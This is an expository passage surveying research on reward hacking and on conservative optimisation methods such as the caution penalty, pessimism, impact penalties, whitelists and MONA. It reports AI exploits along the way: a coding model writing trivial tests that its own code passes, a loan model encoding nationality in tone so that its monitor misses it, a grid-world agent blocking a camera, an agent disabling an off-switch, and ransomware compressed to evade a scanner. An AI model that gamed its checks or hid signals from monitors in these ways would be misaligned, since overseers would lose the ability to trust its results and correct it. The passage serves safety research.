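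Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, a best-of-n search with a single large reward model beat the unselected output in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90 per cent. The method of combining the scores mattered less than this diversity. The plain average was usually at or near the top, and the pessimistic method of taking the lowest score was generally worse.

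Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, about half of its answers came to be written as lists, although only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data had that format. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original. Summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims has few mistakes.

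Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, but probably a better guide to practice, because the preferences in their experiments came from people instead of another neural network.

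Disagreement among raters is another possible warning sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where the model is uncertain and where human preferences conflict. This should help with contested answers, but it can't help when raters all like the same misleading feature, such as a confident tone.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

If evaluators agree on the wrong score for strange options, a developer can penalise strangeness itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty from pessimism. Many reward models end by taking a weighted sum of internal features. Write $h$ for a response's features, measured from their usual average, and $\Delta$ for the error in the weights. The resulting error in the score satisfies

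$$|\Delta^{\top} h| \;\le\; \sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta}\;\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the features vary among familiar responses. The first factor is the typical error on those responses. The second is the new response's distance from them, with each feature measured against its normal variation. If a feature normally varies by 0.1 and a response differs from the average by 1, the distance is 10, and the error could be ten times the usual size. The bound covers wrong weights, but it gives no protection if a good and a bad response have the same features.

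Yu and colleagues estimate unfamiliarity differently, with a method they call *caution*. In reinforcement learning, some agents explore by seeking situations that they predict badly, which researchers call curiosity. Caution reverses this. The language model first answers a set of ordinary questions, and the developer records the reward model's internal features for each answer. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those features. Its error should be small on answers like those it has seen and large on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

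$$r(x) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x) - T(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $T(x)$ is the reward model's features and $P(x)$ is the prediction. Training the predictor requires questions but no human ratings, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

They tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, drawing up to 512 answers per question. They counted an answer as good only if it was correct. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems). The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the peak accuracy over all search sizes, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

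| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding caution raised the peak and removed most of the decline. On BigBench-Hard, it prevented a near-total collapse, but the score still fell 7.5 points from its peak. Surprisingly, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer (last row) worked best on both harder sets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that follows misleading patterns on problems much harder than those it learned from. Caution therefore helped there partly by giving less weight to a bad evaluator, which a developer would do better to replace.

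In one example from Yu and colleagues, caution moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. In another, a question asked for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th place. That answer had also ignored an instruction about how to format the final number. Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar, so caution may have caught the missing format and not the faulty arithmetic.

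The predictor also has to be good at predicting the features of typical answers but bad at predicting those of unusual ones. Larger predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as smaller ones, but accuracy at 512 draws was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2. The larger predictors also predicted unusual answers well, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from typical ones. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model gave at most 74.9 per cent. The strength of the penalty mattered less, and caution worked well on GSM8K over a fairly wide range of settings.

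Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\ln n}$. They treat answers as points in space and true reward as a linear function of their coordinates, and they assume strong conditions on both networks. They intend the proof to illustrate the idea, not to model language realistically. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover one small language model and tasks with short, checkable answers.

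### Lowering scores where the search will go

Engineers face a similar problem when they use a neural network to design things such as materials or robots. They may have thousands of measurements of past designs but be unable to test new ones during the search. A network trained on the measurements can predict the quality of any new design, and gradient ascent can then change a design step by step to raise the prediction. This often produces a design whose quality the network overestimates.

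*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) simulates this search during training. Training repeatedly takes a known design, modifies it with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network's current prediction, and lowers the predicted value of the result. It also raises the predictions for known designs, so that they don't fall too, while still fitting the network to the measurements. After training, the real search starts from the best known design and takes the same number of steps.

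This method searches for likely overestimates and lowers scores mainly where the search would otherwise drift, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty and several technical assumptions, the predictions for designs found this way don't exceed their true values on average. An individual design can still be overrated. The result also applies only near the regions that training explored, so a search with different starting points or many more steps could reach designs it doesn't cover. In their tests, though, the method remained fairly stable when the search ran longer.

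Experiments compared the conservative model with other methods on seven tasks, including the design of superconducting materials, DNA sequences and robot bodies. In a task to design a four-legged robot, the best known design scored 0.565. Ordinary gradient ascent turned it into one that scored 0.293. Gradient ascent on an ensemble's average prediction reached 0.445, and using the lowest prediction reached 0.479, both still below the starting design. The conservative model was the only method to improve on the best known design in all seven tasks. Its normalised average was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the best alternative and 0.750 for ordinary gradient ascent.

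The conservative model's advantage did not hold on every task. On one DNA task it scored 0.945 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.977, although the gap was only about as large as the variation between runs. Trabucco and colleagues also let each method submit 128 designs and scored it on the one that was truly best. An engineer who could build only one design would have less protection against choosing an overrated one.

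### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent that acts over a long period is uncertain about how the world works as well as about the score. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It considers the most probable models, taking just enough of them to cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

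| World model | Probability | Reward of the risky plan | Reward of the safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |

The risky plan scores 0.87 on average, and the safe plan scores 0.59. With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent considers only A and B, where the risky plan's worst result is 0.9, so it still picks the risky plan. With $\beta = 0.95$, it must also consider C, so it picks the safe plan.

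Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. The higher this estimate is relative to the agent's own worst-case value, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor if every plan might earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

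Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, for instance a particular kind of catastrophe. Consider a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, this model fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the truth does. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps it in the set, and any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

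$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to this model. Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. In the previous section, similar hypotheses about unprecedented events defeated a KL penalty, because an agent could exploit an imitator that took them seriously. Here they protect people, because the agent has to plan for them.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism if $w_E$ is small. If $w_E$ is one in a billion, the agent may ignore only a hundred-billionth of its probability to limit the risk to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which would make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over. The guarantee also requires the true world to be among the agent's models, which Demski considers unrealistic. Nobody can compute the agent's choices except in very simple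 settings.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as a new kind of disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the cure to the mentor. But the agent doesn't have to just copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the first more than half the time.

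### Penalising changes to the world

A designer who can't list everything that a proxy leaves out can still assume that large changes are more likely to damage those things than to improve them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn this assumption into a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. They give an agent several auxiliary goals besides its task and measure how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. The agent's reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

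$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent could still earn for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable reward of 10. If pushing a crate into a corner reduces one of these rewards to 4, the penalty is $6\lambda/30$, or $0.2\lambda$. The agent will go around the crate unless the detour would reduce its reward by more than the penalty.

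The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects such as trapping the crate, although none of them was about crates. An irreversible change tends to interfere with many goals, including ones the designer forgot. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in SafeLife, a set of much larger and more chaotic simulated worlds.

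The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent avoid shutdown and so keep more power to pursue every goal. But the basic version still failed a test with an off-switch. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before being shut down. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at the first step barely changed the rewards it could attain. The penalty for disabling the switch was 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would have given about 250. Looking several steps ahead corrects this, but requires a good model of the world.

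If the penalty is too strong, the agent doesn't complete its task. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals. After the penalty, its reward for finishing was therefore $1 - \lambda$, and when $\lambda$ was above 1, it never finished.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a test with language-model agents, which could do favours for others that sometimes harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty reduced the share of harmful favours in trap cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of requested favours that the agents did from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic feedback about which edits had broken something downstream seemed more promising, because it helped agents find safer ways to do the same favours.

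### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

One objection to pessimism is that the search now selects for errors in the penalty. An option remains overrated after the penalty if its proxy error exceeds $\lambda u(x)$, so the argmax favours options with a large error and a small estimated uncertainty.

The Bayesian correction had the same weakness when the raffle winner wrongly treated 100 of 1,000 widget estimates as precise, and subtracting two standard deviations does not fix it. If the estimate for the book is again exactly 10 before the subtraction, there is still a 71 per cent chance that at least one of those 100 widgets beats the book. The chance that at least one of the other 900 does is under 8 per cent.

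A penalty still reduces the problem if it misses few of the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator badly overrates one option in 1,000, as in the earlier example, and the penalty catches 99 per cent of those, only one option in 100,000 is both badly overrated and undetected. The chance that a search of 1,000 options includes such an option falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a search of 100,000 options brings the risk back to 63 per cent, and an exhaustive search will find any undetected exploit that exists. The penalty also helps much less if it tends to miss the same options that the evaluator overrates, as the ensembles did with lists and long summaries.

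Pessimism can also still work when the uncertainty estimate is often too high. Exaggerating the uncertainty of a bad option does no harm, and exaggerating it for a good option matters little if another good option remains. The estimate only has to be high enough for every badly overrated option and reasonably low for at least one good one. This requirement is easier to meet than scoring every option correctly, particularly when the developer has plenty of familiar options that are good enough. It is much harder to meet when the task calls for something new, because the best options are then also unfamiliar.

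The search method also matters. Yu and colleagues tested caution on only 512 independent samples from a language model that had learned nothing about the penalty. They did not test a search that follows the gradient of the adjusted score, which could look for answers that both score highly on the reward model and register as familiar to the predictor. The ensemble experiments suggest that this would be a harder test, because the same pessimistic scores that prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n only reduced it when Coste and colleagues trained a model against them.

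Turner and Baker's objection to alarms also applies to the penalty if the agent aims at a high score. Such an agent could raise its score by making a dangerous step look routine, just as it could by inflating the predicted reward.

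## Restricting which options are considered

A conservative objective lowers the scores of doubtful options but leaves them in the search. Developers can also remove options before the search begins. They can block options they know are bad, allow only options they know are good, limit what a single choice can do, limit how far into the future a choice can earn reward, or control where the options come from.

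### Blocklists

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it learns more about the world, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which the AI does this, so it plans to give people cocaine. When they penalise all the listed drugs, it looks into inventing a new one. When they forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to pay other people to do so. Later it plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. Yudkowsky calls each new plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

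The patches fail because they remove heroin but not the reason it scored well. Heroin produced a feeling that the objective counted as happiness, and many other things produce that feeling too. Once the best option is gone, argmax returns the next best, which is usually similar.

The agent from earlier, with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, shows how many close variants a harmful plan can have. Suppose the plan depends on the actions at 12 particular steps, and the other eight can be anything. A rule against that pattern of 12 actions removes $10^8$ plans. But 108 other patterns differ from it by one action, and each of those also covers $10^8$ plans. If even one of them works about as well as the original, the search will move to it.

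Widening the ban to all poisonous molecules is hard because the set is very complicated to specify, even though the single word "poisonous" names it. This isn't a problem in a simple domain. Someone who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to the centre. Chess has too many options to check this way, but it defines winning exactly, so nobody needs to patch the objective.

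Paul Christiano accepts the argument but doubts its importance, because he doesn't expect sensible people to maximise a crude goal with a list of exceptions. He may be right about how people would design a superintelligence. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA* that developers now deal with exploits mostly by patching them. They point out that patching depends on somebody noticing the bad behaviour, finding a fix that doesn't break the system, and replacing the running version before it does serious damage.

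Patching can also hide the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner that checks its outgoing code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a training penalty, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

Blocking works best when bad options are easy to recognise. In an experiment with three video games, a person watched the first four and a half hours of training and stopped the agent before it made catastrophic moves. A network then learned to block such moves. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had deliberately chosen simple kinds of catastrophe. In Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied, and blocking cut their number by a factor of 50 but not to zero. Blocking also worked better than penalties, since an agent that only lost points for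 catastrophes never stopped causing them.

### Whitelists

With a whitelist, the agent may choose only from options that people have approved. If they forget something, the list leaves out a good option instead of letting in a bad one. Argmax over such a list is safe if people have checked every entry, but as Turner notes, it can't return a plan that they couldn't have specified themselves.

The value lost by using a whitelist depends on the task. Suppose true values are normally distributed and a company has checked 1,000 ordinary options. The best of them is worth about 3.2 standard deviations more than a random one, compared with 4.9 for the best option found by a perfect search of a million. For routine work, the added safety may justify that loss. But if only one option in a billion solves the problem, 1,000 ordinary options have a one-in-a-million chance of including a solution.

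Approving every action is also much weaker than approving every plan. Turning on a gas hob and striking a match are both normal things to do in a kitchen, but waiting too long between them can cause an explosion. Choosing among ten approved actions at each of 20 steps still allows $10^{20}$ unchecked plans.

Engineers can sometimes approve a whole range of options instead of listing each one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a data centre and may do anything within a safe range of settings. This works when engineers know which settings are dangerous. An agent with general access to a computer is harder to restrict. Its developers could stop it from permanently deleting files, but it could still overwrite a file with blanks.

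### Smaller actions

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a design by Christiano in which an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each individual action if the overseer thought about it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is still an argmax, so its safety depends on what counts as an action.

If Arthur has ten buttons and 20 steps, Hugh has to judge 200 choices correctly, rather than $10^{20}$ plans. Suppose Hugh badly overrates one option in 10,000. The chance that he makes at least one such mistake in 200 judgements is about 2 per cent, whereas he would badly overrate about $10^{16}$ of the $10^{20}$ plans.

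A button press also conveys too little information to persuade, since choosing one of ten buttons conveys at most 3.3 bits. Three paragraphs totalling 600 tokens, with the vocabulary assumed earlier, can convey about 9,400 bits, which is enough for a flattering argument, a false claim or a hidden instruction. This is why Turner worries much more about approval of paragraphs than about approval of a few simple actions.

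But Hugh can't judge a button press without knowing the situation, which Arthur's earlier choices may have created. For example, whether Arthur should press "send" depends on the email. Even if Arthur typed it one letter at a time, Hugh still has to understand the text. Small actions make it harder for an agent to mislead an overseer in one move, but the agent could still do it gradually.

### Shorter horizons

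Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed their method for exploits that take several steps. They call it MONA, short for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( r(s_t,a) + E[\text{later rewards}] \big),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $r$ the immediate reward. MONA replaces the rewards that actually arrive later with an overseer's forecast:

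$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( r(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \big).$$

The approval term $r^A$ is high if the overseer expects the action to be useful later. The agent can therefore still learn to take actions whose benefits are all long-term, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. An action gets no extra reward for setting up an exploit the overseer hasn't foreseen.

The simplest test was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. If blocking the camera takes ten extra steps, the agent gains 0.9 points. Under MONA, the overseer's forecast assumes that only one box will go in. A step towards the camera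 delays that, so the forecast drops slightly and the agent heads for the hole instead.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's data. Ordinary training produced an agent that exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time. The agent trained with MONA never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the exploit.

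The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After ordinary training, the model answered a request to sort a list by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the experiment, it earned less reward on its own tests but did better on tests it hadn't written.

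In the remaining test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

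With ordinary training, the system scored above 0.4 by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was positive and mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical figures, it was negative and mentioned that very little disposable income was left. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never raised an alarm. With MONA, the system scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions.

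### What MONA costs and where it fails

The designers wanted the lower score in the loan test, but in other tasks MONA will lose something valuable. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because human experts didn't see its value in advance. An agent trained with MONA can still do more than copy people. If the approval term correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step at every point and the expert may not. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were too small to justify its drawbacks.

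Developers can trade some safety for performance by letting the agent count rewards from several steps ahead. In the grid world, a longer horizon helped the agent cope with inaccurate forecasts, but beyond some length the agent began to block the camera. The horizon could be longer before this happened when blocking took two or three boxes instead of one. A developer who doesn't know how many steps the easiest exploit needs can only guess at a safe horizon.

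MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, which might severely limit a very capable agent.

The forecast also must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone again, because the copy responded to it. The researchers expect a similar problem with a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the exploit without understanding it.

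Heath replaced the ideal forecasts in Camera Dropbox with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to an exploit, and Heath used the difference between the estimates as approval. The best agent never exploited the camera but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to exploit the camera. The result shows that good forecasts matter a lot for performance, but provides very little evidence about whether learned ones are safe.

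### Restricting where the options come from

Without changing the rules, a developer can also rely on the *generator*, the part of a system that proposes options. People, and models that imitate them, propose options that experience has already filtered, which is why a traveller thinks of taxis and trains before helicopters.

A short list from such a source makes the optimizer's curse mild. Turner and Baker describe a person who is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy while considering the second. That person may miss the best direction, but the mistake won't kill them.

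The protection weakens as the generator improves. Quantilizers rely on the same filter, and they also lose its protection when the task needs something that people would almost never do. One of Turner's critics adds that training a planner to find better plans should also make it better at finding misleading ones. A limited planner will miss some plans, but there is no reason to expect the missed plans to be the dangerous ones.

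### Choosing what to think about

Turner proposes that the agent itself should restrict the search. It can decide which plans to think about next and how long to think, and leave large parts of the option space unexplored. He expects a sensible agent to see no benefit in spending its next few minutes imagining someone trying to manipulate it.

He illustrates this with a boy who wants to work hard at school. Before class, his friends start talking about a video game. The boy predicts that he will be distracted in his maths lesson and works out that the conversation would be the cause. He then looks for a way out of it and asks a friend about a homework problem as he walks off. The boy notices one obstacle to something he cares about and thinks of one way to remove it, without comparing all the possible ways to spend the morning.

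A supporter of the proposal explains how such an agent would reject argmax. An ordinary planner predicts the results of carrying out a plan. A reflective agent also predicts the results of using a particular method of finding plans. If it understands its own weaknesses, it will predict that listing every plan and taking the top one would produce a plan that it wrongly rates best. So it would reject that method, just as it would reject a plan it expected to fail.

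The earlier example of an evaluator that was exactly right about 999 options in 1,000 gives a rough idea of the benefit. An agent that knew it had this error rate could calculate that considering more than about 150 options would make its choices worse, and stop there. But it would have to know its error rate, and the agents that most need this restraint may be the ones that wrongly trust their judgement.

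### Is it still argmax on a smaller set?

Wei Dai objects that an agent that excludes part of the search space still maximises over the rest, which may contain plans that fool it. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans and that most of the work is thinking of them, and he finds it misleading to call the final comparison argmax. He grants that some risk remains but asks how large it is. An agent trying to avoid being fooled should run into far fewer plans that fool it than an agent that benefits from such plans.

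Another critic replies that if designers knew which plans were misleading, they would already be halfway to solving alignment. This objection has some force, and Turner and Baker themselves argue that an alarm for suspicious plans only moves the problem into the alarm. Avoiding a whole region of plans is somewhat easier, because the agent can decide to do so before it has worked out any plan in detail, and it can't be persuaded by a plan it has never considered. But the agent still needs to recognise the region without examining the plans in it.

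Dai's example of disastrous religions and ideologies is not very reassuring here, because people already choose what to think about. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerously misleading. Someone who considers three plans has a 0.0003 per cent chance of encountering such a plan, but eight billion people who each consider three plans a day would encounter about 24,000 a day.

Turner blames most such cases on deliberate manipulation, but adds that the major religions were probably shaped by which ideas spread best, without anyone intending it. This seems to support Dai's view, because if ideas can become more persuasive just by being passed on, a large group of AI agents could develop misleading ones with no manipulator among them, much as cheats spread between the agents in Vaid's experiments. Dai would prefer to understand correct reasoning well enough that an AI could safely consider any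 plan, or at least to know which plans are dangerous to think about, but nobody knows how to do either.

### Would a wider search win?

Giving up argmax may put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. One reader of Turner's essays argued that such an AI would lose a fair economic contest against an equally capable one that keeps argmax. Turner thinks the argmax AI would lose, because it wastes effort defending itself against its own search.

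This is a good answer about exhaustive search with a fallible evaluator, but it doesn't cover searches that find the exact maximum without looking at most of the options. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, with ten possible actions at each step, and its score is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring steps. A computer can work through the steps in order, keeping only the best route to each action, and find the highest-scoring of all $10^{20}$ plans after about 1,900 small calculations. This search wastes very little effort, and it will find any error in the score that benefits a plan.

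Turner's answer also assumes that the rival suffers from its own mistakes. A trading company that maximises profit can measure profit quite accurately, and it doesn't become less competitive when its plans harm people outside the company. The benefits of restraint are most likely to outweigh its disadvantages where a misleading plan hurts the agent that adopts it.

### When most effective plans are dangerous

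Every restriction so far depends on enough good options remaining. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold's paraphrase of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, questions whether enough would remain for hard goals. Of all possible plans for curing cancer, Wentworth expects most of the effective ones to involve acquiring a lot of power and resources, because these help with almost anything. He also expects most ways of acquiring them to be bad for people, because human values take a lot of information to specify and an arbitrary plan will not respect them. The danger would then lie in the plans themselves, even if they came from an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions.

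Reading the plans before using them might not be enough. Suppose one effective plan in 1,000 is harmless, and a reviewer accepts every harmless plan but also 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 effective plans, the reviewer would accept the harmless one and about ten dangerous ones, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted plans would be harmless.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied by substituting other tasks for "cure cancer", from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof produced with Claude in 2026 supports that guess. Ngo therefore wants to know what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks. He hopes that the first AIs that can do major scientific work will be much worse at gaining power than at science.

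Other commenters suggested that the line depends on how closely a task is tied to the outside world. Even chess becomes risky if the oracle may use any means to win. One commenter imagined the oracle advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to hint that somebody knows about an affair. A program that can only output legal moves can't do this, and legal moves are enough to win. Nobody has found a comparably small set of actions sufficient to cure cancer.

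Wentworth's argument also depends on counting plans as if each were equally likely to be proposed. A generator that imitates medical researchers would mostly propose experiments and drug trials, however many power-seeking plans exist. This makes the argument much weaker for work that resembles what people already do, but less so for goals nobody has achieved, because the generator then has no successful examples to imitate.
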